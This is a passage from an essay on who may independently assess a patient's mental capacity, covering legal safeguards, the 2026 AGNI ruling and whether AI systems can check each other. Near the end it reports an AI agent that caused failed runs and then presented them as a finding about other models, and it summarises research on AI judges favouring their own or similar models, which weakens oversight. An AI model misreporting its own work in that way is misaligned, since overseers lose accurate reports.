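|---|---|
| No stake | A locum who backed the amputation last week leaves the hospital for good tonight. The surgeon asks him to sign a form from the notes, and nobody will review it. |
| No part in the recommendation | A manager who needs her bed has never discussed the operation. The surgeon asks her to read the notes and sign. |
| Not chosen or paid by an interested party | A nephew who lives rent-free in her house begged the surgeon to operate. He now volunteers his opinion by telephone. |
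| Own access | The surgeon appoints himself. He sees her every morning and has read every page of her notes. |
| Answerable | The surgeon relies on a colleague's note and never speaks to her, but her daughter has a lawyer who can get his finding before a judge within days. |

Having no stake and having had no part in the recommendation are separate conditions, though they overlap because people like their advice to prove right. The locum meets only the first. He will never learn what happened to Mrs Marsh, but he made up his mind about her leg before anyone asked him about her capacity.

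Someone can meet all five requirements and still be biased. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board had nothing to gain from Scott Starson's treatment, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that the board had let its view of his best interests affect its finding about his capacity. Judges may also want to protect the person in front of them. Independence removes some causes of bias and gives other people a chance to notice the rest.

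### Rules about who may assess

Switzerland's main rule relies on assessors to judge their own impartiality. Under the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019), assessors must reflect on their own values and conflicts of interest and be open about them. Anyone whose values or conflicts of interest cause "substantial partiality" should not conduct the assessment. This rule is broader than the usual conflict-of-interest policy, which mainly covers money. It would apply to the psychiatrist who left late-abortion cases to a colleague.

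However, the assessor decides whether his own partiality is substantial. In the Swiss survey of senior doctors, 22% said their values had no influence on their judgements of capacity, and a doctor who believes that will see no reason to step aside. The guidelines also do not treat having recommended the treatment as a reason to withdraw. They describe a general practitioner who has known a patient for years as often well placed to assess her.

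The guidelines provide more safeguards after a finding. The assessor must give written reasons and consider opposing arguments. The patient can inspect the record, propose changes, ask for a second opinion and, if necessary, go to the child and adult protection authority. In cases of conflict, the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences suggests consulting an outside psychiatrist or memory clinic, partly to protect the patient's relationship with the doctor. The survey came out five years before the guidelines, so it can't show whether they changed what doctors do.

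England has stricter rules for decisions to confine someone in a hospital or care home when they lack capacity to agree to being there. The rules began with the case of HL, an autistic man who could not consent to being in hospital. Staff at Bournewood Hospital admitted him without any legal procedure because he did not resist. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the hospital had unlawfully deprived him of his liberty, and Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS).

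The home or hospital must apply to the local council, which arranges assessments. Schedule A1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to show, among other things, that the person has a mental disorder, lacks capacity to decide about staying, and is there in her best interests. According to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*, the process requires two independent assessors, a representative for the person, and a way to challenge the result in the Court of Protection.

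The rules are less strict than that sounds. Regulations made in 2008 bar the person's relatives, and anyone with a financial interest in her care, from carrying out any of the assessments. They also bar anyone involved in her care from assessing her best interests. They do not bar a doctor involved in her care from carrying out the mental health assessment, and either the mental health assessor or the best interests assessor may judge her capacity. The council also picks the assessors and is often paying for the placement. In an emergency, the home can authorise itself to keep someone for up to seven days while it waits for the council.

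DoLS would not help Mrs Marsh much, because an authorisation covers her confinement and not her treatment. Unless her case reaches a judge, English law therefore gives her more protection against being confined than against being operated on. An outside assessor might consider whether she can decide to stay on the ward, while the surgeon would still judge whether she can refuse the amputation.

The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017) is a model law that American states can adopt. When a judge orders an evaluation under it, the evaluator must have nothing to gain or lose from the guardianship and no other conflict of interest. Because the rule covers losses as well as gains, it could exclude a doctor who fears for her licence. But a judge who already has enough information may skip the evaluation unless the person facing guardianship asks for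 one, and that information may be a report from the hospital seeking the guardianship.

### Outside opinions, tribunals and advocates

The Strasbourg court has come to demand outside evidence in psychiatric detention cases. Since *Winterwerp v Netherlands* in 1979, a state that detains someone for mental disorder has needed objective medical evidence, except in an emergency. In *X v Finland* (2012), a hospital had kept a woman there on the opinions of two of its own doctors. The court treated the chance to get a second, independent psychiatric opinion as an important protection against arbitrary decisions, and found that Finnish law did not give her that chance.

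The court also looks at how thoroughly the domestic judge examined the case. In *Shtukaturov v Russia* (2008), a Russian court had removed a man's legal capacity at his mother's request. He did not know about the case, the judge never met him, and the hearing lasted ten minutes. The judge had no stake in the result and no part in the mother's request, but relied only on a psychiatric report. These rulings concern detention or the loss of all legal capacity, so they don't directly give a patient like Mrs Marsh a right to an outside assessor for one operation.

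In Ontario, a patient who disagrees with a finding of incapacity can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board for free. The board must normally begin its hearing within seven days, and the doctor must hold off the disputed treatment in the meantime, except in an emergency. In England, by contrast, Ms B waited almost a year between her psychiatrists' changed reports and a judge's ruling. But even Ontario's board mostly helps patients who object, because those who agree to everything have no reason to apply.

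An advocate can help someone who would not manage an application alone. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an NHS body that proposes serious treatment for a person who lacks capacity must instruct an independent advocate if the person has no family or friends to consult. The advocate can ask for a further medical opinion and challenge the decision. But this duty begins only once somebody has concluded that the person lacks capacity. Mrs Marsh would not qualify because she has a daughter.

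The independence of a second opinion depends on how the second assessor is chosen. The surgeon has no say if Mrs Marsh chooses, but if he can keep ringing colleagues until one agrees with him that she lacks capacity, each call makes that finding more likely. A structured interview makes the assessor ask every patient the same questions and leaves a record that others can check, but the surgeon could still conduct it himself and score a doubtful answer against her.

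| Safeguard | No stake | No part in the recommendation | Outside appointment | Own access | Review the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rule on stepping aside | If the assessor recognises it | No | No | Usually | Second opinion, then the authority |
| DoLS assessors | No family tie or financial interest | Only for best interests | Council chooses | Yes | Court of Protection |
| US uniform act's evaluator | Yes | Not expressly | Judge chooses | Yes | The judge |
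| Ontario's board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the hearing | Appeal to a court |
| Advocate | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Helps her get there |
| Second opinion | Varies | Usually | Only if the patient chooses | Varies | Varies |
| Structured interview | No | No | No | Yes | Leaves a record |

### How much a second assessor can change

In the earlier example of 100 patients who refused treatment, their own doctor overrode 20 of the 80 who had capacity and missed one of the 20 who lacked it, while a visiting assessor misjudged 20% of each group. Suppose a finding of incapacity requires both of them to agree. The visitor sees the 39 patients the doctor found incapable, and only those she also finds incapable lose the right to decide.

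| What the visitor does | Capable patients overridden | Incapable patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| There is no visitor | 20 | 1 |
| Forms her own view every time | 4 | About 5 |
| Copies the doctor half the time | 12 | About 3 |
| Copies the doctor every time | 20 | 1 |

If the visitor's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, 16 more capable people keep the right to decide and about four more incapable people go without protection. The arrangement is then an improvement unless leaving an incapable person to decide is more than about four times as bad as overriding a capable one. This is much better than replacing the doctor with the visitor, which preserved that right for only four more capable people. Nearly all of the gain depends on the visitor making her own judgment, and there is no gain if she copies the doctor's.

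An honest visitor in this example would reject about 20 of the doctor's 39 findings. If reviewers in a real system upheld almost every finding, the doctors might be far more accurate than the one in this example, or the reviewers might be copying them. The rate alone can't show which, so someone who did not know the first results would have to reassess a random sample of patients.

Evidence that outside assessors change results is limited. An independent psychiatrist changed the hospital's view of Ms B's capacity. At the American hospital with the racial disparity in referrals, psychiatrists found incapacity in only 95 of 181 cases, so they were not simply confirming the doctors' suspicions. But those doctors had asked for an assessment because they were unsure, so the figures leave out cases in which a doctor was sure and didn't ask. On the English wards that Poole observed, an independent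 advocate reassessed one patient and agreed with the consultant.

Reassessment can also lead to more findings of incapacity. In the studies that Okai and colleagues reviewed, researchers who interviewed patients found incapacity more often than clinicians had, so having such interviewers reassess every patient in a hospital would probably take the decision away from more people. None of these studies compares similar patients with and without an independent assessor, a comparison that would show how much the safeguard helps.

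### How a second look fails

Assessments probably most often fail to be independent because the assessor relies on the file, as Mr Collier's team seems to have done when the registrar found an entry saying that he lacked capacity. DoLS formally allows a version of this, in which a council can reuse an assessment up to a year old if it meets the requirements and there is no reason to doubt that it is still accurate. This is sensible for someone with advanced dementia, but if the first assessor was wrong, the mistake can last another year without anyone meeting the person again.

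Keeping the file from the second assessor would cause other mistakes. At the Maudsley Hospital, agreement between assessors improved when the panel had a short summary of each patient's history. It may be best to give the second assessor the history but withhold the first assessor's conclusion until she has written down her own. A separate administrator could do this at little expense, though in a small hospital the second assessor would probably hear the conclusion informally.

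Two assessors may also share an outlook. Sweden's old abortion law required two doctors to believe a woman, which did little to protect her if both disapproved of abortion. The experts in KK's case were unanimous, although nobody had fully explained her options. Another psychiatrist with the same training and incomplete information would have made the finding look stronger without making it more accurate. An assessor from another profession might help more, since some psychiatrists thought social workers were less inclined to find incapacity in borderline cases.

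Another weakness is routine approval. Steven Neary, a young autistic man, left his father's home at the end of 2009 for what was meant to be a short stay in council care, and Hillingdon council kept him for almost a year. The council both decided to keep him and authorised his detention under DoLS. In *Hillingdon v Neary* (2011), Mr Justice Peter Jackson held that the detention was unlawful. He faulted the council for not scrutinising the assessments properly, not appointing an advocate sooner and not taking the case to court. He wrote that a best interests assessment is "anything but a routine piece of paperwork". Nobody disputed that Mr Neary lacked capacity, so the case concerns the council's supervision rather than the finding of incapacity, but the same officials would have been reading the capacity assessments.

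High caseloads make careful reading harder. After the Supreme Court widened the meaning of deprivation of liberty in 2014, applications rose about tenfold in a year. The law firm Mills & Reeve (2025) put the backlog at more than 123,000 cases. In recent years councils have completed only about a fifth of applications within the legal limit of 21 days. Until an assessor arrives, the person usually stays where the care home has put her, based on the home's own view that she can't decide.

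### What the AGNI ruling changed

Under the "acid test" in that 2014 decision, *Cheshire West*, an arrangement deprived someone of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if she was happy there. As Lady Hale put it, "A gilded cage is still a cage". Lawyers also understood that someone who lacked capacity to agree to her care could never validly consent to being confined.

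On 2 June 2026 seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled it. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland had asked whether a minister could issue a code under which people who lack capacity may still consent to confinement by expressing their wishes. Lawyers call the case AGNI after her office. Sales and Simler (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, the judgment with which the other five agreed, held that he could, and changed the law in two ways:

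- Whether an arrangement deprives someone of her liberty now depends on many factors together, including the type and effect of the restrictions, their purpose, how normal the setting is, and whether she objects.
- Someone who lacks capacity can give "valid consent" to confinement if she has a basic understanding of her situation and can show that she accepts it. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

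The judgment applied this to two sisters from the 2014 case. One, MEG, lived in an NHS facility, took tranquillisers and was sometimes physically restrained. Sales and Simler thought she had not been deprived of her liberty, because she was happy there and the restrictions were meant for her care.

The ruling takes the independent check away from some people, but it does not change the test for capacity or who applies it.

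1. A care home finds that a resident lacks capacity to decide where to live.
2. The home judges that she is content and that her life there is reasonably normal.
3. It concludes that it is not depriving her of her liberty, so it makes no application to the council.
4. No outside assessor looks at either judgement.

The home has excellent access to her but may meet none of the other four requirements. It earns fees while she stays, it wrote or agreed to her care plan, nobody outside the home appointed it to assess her, and she may have no practical way to reach a reviewer. She may also lose the non-means-tested legal aid that someone under an authorisation can use to challenge it.

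#### The arguments about contented residents

The judges knew that fewer people would get these safeguards. In their view, *Cheshire West* had stretched the meaning of detention to protect vulnerable people, which put "the cart before the horse". Over 400,000 people in the United Kingdom counted as deprived of their liberty under the old test, many of them in places they liked. The Attorney General argued that the assessments intruded on their lives and families and wasted money. Other protections remain, such as the right to private and family life, yearly reviews of care plans, and the council's duty to investigate abuse.

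There is also a good practical argument. With 123,000 cases waiting, an assessor who visits a contented resident has less time to visit one who wants to leave. The Association of Directors of Adult Social Services hoped the ruling would let councils concentrate on the people most in need.

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that intervened in the case, replied that contentment is hard to recognise, because people with learning disabilities or mental illness may go along with things out of suggestibility or fear of what will happen if they don't. Sales and Simler accepted that it can be difficult, but did not think the difficulty of discovering some people's wishes justified ignoring everybody's. That seems right as an account of what "consent" ought to mean, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a doubt is serious. Mrs MacVicar's attitude to her nursing home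 changed within days, and whether anyone thought there was serious doubt would have depended on which day they asked and how much they wanted the move to go ahead.

The Strasbourg court's ruling in *Stankov v Bulgaria* (2015) gave the charities some support. It applied to care homes the principle that consent to admission is valid only if a fair procedure has established the person's capacity to give it. The Supreme Court read the passage as being about whether Mr Stankov had given up his right to complain, not whether Bulgaria had deprived him of his liberty. There are reasons to read it that way, since the Strasbourg court was deciding both points together and later cases kept to the older approach. If the charities were right, somebody would have to test capacity properly before relying on a resident's agreement.

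The ruling makes objection the main way to get an outside assessor, which risks repeating the problem in HL's case, where he got no procedure because he was compliant. The Supreme Court added that compliance may carry little weight when staff are sedating someone, as they were with HL. Even so, the law on confinement now takes much the same approach as the bad habit the trainee described to Poole's colleagues, in which wards assess "placid" patients only if they object.

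The Department of Health and Social Care tries to limit the risk in its June guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). It says staff should ask how they know what a person understands and wants, not just whether she complies. They should watch for sedation, fear and a wish not to be a burden, and refer doubtful cases to the council. Even so, the department expects far fewer authorisations in the long run. In a letter to the health secretary, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked how the system would prevent rushed or poor judgements about consent. Referral works only if staff at the home notice their own doubt, and noticing it may bring the home paperwork and a dispute it could lose.

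### How judges have applied it

In the first reported decision, *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, the judge seemed reluctant to abandon the old approach and thought it "very likely" that P's arrangements deprived P of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with AGNI, since P's situation appeared less restrictive than MEG's.

Judge Burrows has since gone further in the Supreme Court's direction. BM, a 16-year-old, had three staff to himself, was constantly supervised, and could be restrained. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding deprivation of liberty in an “efficient, and relatively speedy” way* (2026) reports that the judge called the case finely balanced but found no deprivation of liberty, because the arrangements were a form of disability support that BM experienced as safe. The judge added that he would not have found valid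 consent, because BM was contented but did not sufficiently understand the restrictions.

The Supreme Court's precaution about serious doubt has a weakness, because it applies only to whether someone has consented. A judge who decides that the arrangements are not confinement doesn't need to answer that question. BM's contentment was too uncertain a guide to his wishes to count as consent, but it still helped to show that he was not confined. BM at least had a judge to weigh this, whereas in most care homes the manager will weigh such evidence.

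People who object have fared better. Open Justice Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* concerns a case in which a person's protests against a curfew were strong evidence of a deprivation of liberty. Kitzinger (2026), in *Judge authorises medical treatment and DOLS in hospital following AGNI*, watched a judge authorise the treatment and detention of a man who thought nothing was wrong with him and kept removing his cannulas. Judges did not explain in detail how AGNI applies to hospitals until November 2026, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026).

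Open Justice Court of Protection also quotes a lawyer, acting for a person whose care was before the court, who said that AGNI had led councils to try to end proceedings inappropriately. This is one side's complaint, and councils may be right to end cases that the new law makes unnecessary. But Garden Court Chambers' *Impact of AGNI deprivation of liberty and the Court of Protection* predicts that lawyers will argue mainly about whether a deprivation exists, where they used to argue about whether the care was as unrestrictive as it could be. A resident who lost the argument about deprivation could then never get to argue for less restrictive care, even if that argument would have improved her life.

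Judge Burrows has also considered whether a person outside DoLS needs an independent check. He held that the care of twin sisters PK and MK did not deprive them of their liberty. Counsel argued that the council could not both impose the restrictions and be the only judge of whether they remained proportionate. She relied on *Nikolyan v Armenia* (2019), in which the Strasbourg court had criticised an outdated psychiatric report and poor protection against conflicts of interest. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026), the judge rejected the idea that anyone independent of the state had to be involved. He said Armenia had removed a man's legal capacity altogether, while care reviews, safeguarding duties and advocates protected the sisters.

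Those protections are real, and the judge also noted that the Court of Appeal in the Haringey case had emphasised advocates for people with no suitable relative. But the council reviews its own care plans, and an advocate can object but cannot overrule anyone. Although the sisters still have some access to a person who will speak for them, they have lost the regular visit from an assessor whose job was to ask whether the council and the home were right.

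### The replacement that has not arrived

The Mental Capacity (Amendment) Act 2019 created the Liberty Protection Safeguards to replace DoLS. They were meant to start in 2020, but ministers postponed them several times, and in April 2023 the government delayed them until after the next election. Mondaq reports that in October 2025 the new government promised a consultation in the first half of 2026.

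The new scheme would extend protection to 16- and 17-year-olds and to more settings, including people's own homes. According to Hill Dickinson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards* (2026), it would also move decisions to the bodies closest to a person's care. An NHS hospital trust now has to apply to a council to confine someone in its own hospitals, but under the new scheme it would generally authorise this itself. Someone who does not provide the person's day-to-day care or treatment would review each case beforehand, but often only on paper. A specially trained professional would normally have to meet the person if there was reason to think they did not want to be there.

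Like AGNI, this scheme gives the most thorough check to people who object, but a contented resident would at least get a reviewer who is not involved in her immediate care. After AGNI, however, the home may decide that the scheme does not cover her, because it too applies only to deprivations of liberty. Parliament could change that. As the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out, the European Convention sets a minimum, and domestic law can protect more people.

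BIHR's *AGNI*, a practitioner's commentary, notes that the department's guidance on the ruling did not mention the promised consultation. Even if ministers go ahead with the scheme, Mental Capacity Law and Policy expects a considerable wait before it is fully in force. Until then, councils are applying safeguards designed in 2007 to people who qualify under a 2026 definition, with a backlog left over from the 2014 test.

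## Whether one AI system can check another independently

Independent assessors are scarce, which is one reason for the DoLS backlog. A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in writing. It can read a patient's file in seconds, and a hospital could run as many copies as it needed.

BastionGPT's *Capacity & Competency Evaluation*, a page from a firm that sells an AI assistant to clinicians, explains the four abilities used in American capacity assessments and offers a sample report. Such a tool could save Mrs Marsh's surgeon an hour of typing. But if it drafted his assessment from his own notes, she would still have only one assessor, and a fluent paragraph about her "inability to weigh the risks" could hide the fact that his only ground was her refusal.

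### Three models and 234 court cases

When a Turkish civil court doubts whether an adult can manage her affairs, it can ask a medical board for an opinion. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 234 such cases from one hospital. Each model received the relevant law and a standard summary of each file, without the board's conclusion, and had to choose one of five outcomes. The table shows how many cases each model matched the board on. It omits a single case about extravagance or addiction, which all three matched.

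| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship for mental disorder | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, for old age, disability or illness | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A legal adviser only | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |

Overall, the models matched the board in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases, but a program that recommended full guardianship every time would have matched it in 65.8%. The models did well at the extremes and badly in between, where an assessor's judgement matters most. In the 27 cases of guardianship at the person's own request, they mostly recommended full guardianship instead.

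That is partly excusable, because this kind of guardianship legally depends on the person asking for it, and the summaries didn't mention whether she had. Because of that omission, the study also can't show whether a person's choice affects a model's assessment of her capacity. The board's opinion is also an imperfect standard. If the board was too ready to find incapacity in people who objected, a model that matched it perfectly would have the same bias.

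The human checks on the models' reasoning are more troubling. Specialists flagged any output that recommended full guardianship without clear justification or ignored gentler alternatives. They flagged four of 702 outputs, although the three models together got 59 of their 81 answers wrong in the own-request cases. The specialists may have thought the answers reasonable on the facts supplied. Either way, they failed to flag wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations, and a busy surgeon might do the same. In a small trial with 60 cases, two specialists revised 6.7% of their assessments with a model's advice and 13.3% without it. The advice may have helped them get it right sooner, or it may have stopped them from thinking again.

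*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* comes closer to Mrs Marsh's situation. It put 44 invented cases about patient autonomy to three models and a panel of physicians. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is in distress but knows who and where he is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. Someone who answers "yes" could mean that he lacks capacity or just that he ought to go. To find out whether his refusal affected a model's view of his capacity, researchers would have to ask about capacity separately and compare the answer with one about a man who accepted help.

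### Asking the same model again

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends amputating Mrs Marsh's leg, she refuses, and the hospital opens a new session with the same system to ask whether she has capacity. The new session has no memory of the recommendation. But when Aydogan and colleagues put all 234 cases to the models again a month later, the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers. Although this consistency is desirable, because similar patients should get similar findings, it also means that asking again adds almost no information.

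A copy may also favour what the first session produced. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models tend to prefer their own writing. A comment on a forum post about the research suggests that a model grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the two. A copy would make the same mistakes and so mark them as correct.

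Later tests found similar preferences. *AI Research Briefs* summarises an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 chose between human-written and model-written texts about 109 products and 100 scientific papers. It chose the model's product description 87% to 88% of the time and the model's abstract 77% of the time. This alone doesn't prove bias, because the model's texts might have been better.

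According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their text so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures it had caused as a key finding about the other models' abilities. An AI assessor that cut Mrs Marsh off after thirty seconds could likewise record her unfinished answer as an inability to reason. People also make this kind of mistake, as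 Ms B's hospital did over her wavering.

These experiments tested the grading of texts and answers, and the results might not hold for judgements of capacity. Still, a copy of the system that recommended the amputation would very probably agree that it was the right operation, and would then find her refusal as odd as the surgeon does.

### Mistakes that different models share

The hospital could buy its second assessor from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference that makes, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with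 about 13% by chance.

Two AI systems sometimes give the same wrong answer without sharing a flaw, because some wrong answers would tempt any assessor. For capacity assessments, the more relevant measure is how often two assessors are wrong about the same patients. How often they agree when both are wrong is uninformative if the only possible findings are "has capacity" and "lacks capacity", because they then always agree.

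Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for the other features they measured. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different company names can make almost all the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

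AI judges also tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. They measured similarity with a variant of kappa that adjusts for each model's accuracy. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arose because more accurate models were also more alike, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

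In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, where the researchers knew the right answers, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Models can also share flaws with people, which matters if a human is supposed to check them. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 35 physicians and psychologists and seven models to judge patients with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly linked to decisions about eligibility for support, though with so few judges the study could have missed a real link. The models' self-reported intellectual humility was higher than the clinicians', but it was unrelated to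 how consistent the models' decisions were. A hospital therefore shouldn't take a system's modest tone as a sign that it has checked itself.

### What a panel is worth

Suppose n assessors each estimate how likely it is that a patient lacks capacity, and the hospital takes the average. Each estimate contains a random error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Any two assessors' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is then

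(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If m assessors made unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent assessors the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If n assessors have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent assessors. With ten assessors and a correlation of 0.6, m is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more assessors hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7. The formula comes from survey statistics, and researchers have recently applied it to panels of AI judges.

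| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Independent judges it is worth | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges choosing the better of two answers | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Judges checking product labels for online shops | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Invented example | 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), unanimous agreement among ten judges was equivalent to only 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 correlated judges still outperformed each of its members, so such a panel can be useful. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families did not do meaningfully better than the best one alone.

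The formula also has a limit, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), because it compares ordinary averages directly only if every judge's errors vary equally. When one assessor is much better than the others, adding the others can make the combined judgment worse. In the 18 Turkish cases where the board recommended only a legal adviser, for example, Gemini matched the board 14 times and the other two models three times each. A majority vote needs two models to be right, so it could have been right in at most six of those cases. In the 27 own-request cases, the three models gave 22 correct answers between them, so a vote could have been right in at most 11.

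#### A bias they all have

Averaging reduces random error but does not reduce a bias that every assessor shares. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a patient lacks capacity at 40%, so she should keep the right to decide. But every assessor overestimates this probability by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

A single assessor's estimate will fall below the 50% line, and so be right by chance, about 40% of the time. If ten assessors with unrelated errors average their estimates, that chance falls to about 21%, and with a hundred it is under 1%. The larger panel is therefore more likely to be wrong, even though its members' errors have a correlation of zero, which is ideal by the formula.

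AI assessors may share a readiness to trade people's autonomy for their welfare. This could make them less likely to find capacity, since clinicians who put autonomy first were more likely to find it. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models from different companies gave similar answers to many questions about the long-term future. The models were generally willing to let humans give up decisions to AI if the gains in welfare were large enough, though they differed over how large and disagreed more about human authority. The test was exploratory, designed to cost less than $20, and its questions about humanity's future were very different from a patient's decision about a gangrenous foot. But if assessors did share this leaning, adding more of them wouldn't remove it.

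#### Human assessors from one profession

The same arithmetic applies to two psychiatrists who trained in the same hospital and fear the same inquest. It is hard to measure how correlated their errors are, because there is no definitive test of capacity to check their findings against. But when two assessors disagree about a yes-or-no finding, exactly one of them is wrong, so assessors who often disagree can't be making all the same mistakes.

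The five doctors in Marson's study agreed on 56% of their judgements about people with mild Alzheimer's disease. If they were equally accurate, their errors had an average correlation of at most 0.12, and the five were equivalent to at least 3.4 independent doctors. They may still have been poor assessors, because random judgements would also be independent.

High agreement is harder to interpret because it can occur whether or not the raters tend to make the same errors. The two Maudsley researchers agreed about 91% of patients. If each was wrong about 5% of patients, their errors were almost unrelated (a correlation of about 0.05). If each was wrong about 20%, the correlation was about 0.72, and the two together were little better than one. The raters suspected that they had all been readier to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment, which is a reason not to assume that their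 errors were almost unrelated.

### Making the assessors less alike

Using a judge from another developer helps somewhat. On the shopping task, the errors of two judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families are equivalent to 1.5.

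Suppose two assessors judge the earlier group of 80 capable people who refused treatment. The first wrongly finds 25% of them incapable, the second wrongly finds 20% incapable, and both must find a person incapable before that person loses the right to decide. If the correlations from the shopping task held here, which is a large assumption, the results would be as follows.

| Second assessor | Correlation of errors | Capable patients overridden |
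|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Model from the same family | 0.53 | About 11 |
| Model from another family | 0.34 | About 9 |
| Fully independent assessor | 0 | 4 |

Even the model from the same family protects nine people, about as many as the human visitor who copied the doctor half the time. A model from another family protects two or three more. Protecting most of the rest would require the models' errors to be unrelated, which neither a new supplier nor new instructions seems to achieve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors.

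Different training data might do more to make two systems independent, but a buyer can seldom tell what a model learned from. The features Kim and colleagues could observe, including company and accuracy, explained between about a third and three-fifths of the variation in how often two models shared wrong answers. A hospital would therefore do better to compare two systems' mistakes on test cases than to rely on their labels. Differences in those mistakes may be worth looking for. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, the strong models improved more if the two had started out making different mistakes.

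Giving the assessors different roles may also help if the roles change what each one finds out. If one copy argued that Mrs Marsh has capacity and another argued that she lacks it, both would be relying on the same file. If the file omits her husband's two years of helplessness, neither copy will mention them. Ten more experts might not have helped KK either, since nobody had fully explained her options. One assessor could instead talk to Mrs Marsh while another, who had not seen the surgeon's notes, asked her daughter what her mother had always said about operations. A human could do either job, and the human's mistakes might overlap less with a model's than another model's would, though Wodziński and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't assume this.

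Researchers can, however, test AI assessors for bias much more easily than they can test doctors. The experiment in which doctors watch the same patient choose either surgery or drugs would need a few hundred doctors, because a doctor who had seen both versions would guess its purpose. A model keeps no memory between sessions unless someone gives it one, so researchers could show it both versions of a thousand different interviews. They wouldn't need to know which patients had capacity. If the model found incapacity more often when the patient rejected the treatment it had recommended, whichever treatment that was, they would have measured the effect of disagreement directly. They could then run the same interviews through models from other companies to find out whether a second system would correct this bias or repeat it.

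## Independent assessment if only superintelligent systems could perform it

Researchers who test today's models for bias can read the interviews themselves and say where they think a model went wrong. They might not be able to do this with a superintelligent system, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. If such a system judged capacity much better than people do, a doctor who overruled it would usually be wrong. If it had also recommended Mrs Marsh's treatment, it would be in her surgeon's position, and no human could give a useful second opinion.

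That suggests an argument against all findings of incapacity in such a world:

1. A finding of incapacity is legitimate only if the assessor is independent of whoever would then decide.
2. It is also legitimate only if the assessor is reliable.
3. Only superintelligent systems would be reliable assessors.
4. Superintelligent systems would also make the decisions for people found incapable, so they could not be independent.
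5. No finding of incapacity would therefore be legitimate.

This drastic conclusion follows from the other four claims. Mrs Marsh could refuse the amputation even in the version of her conversation where she looks forward to walking on the healed foot. So could a man with a fever who mistakes the nurse for his mother. Anyone who wants to protect these two has to show that one of the four claims is false.

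### Independence and accuracy

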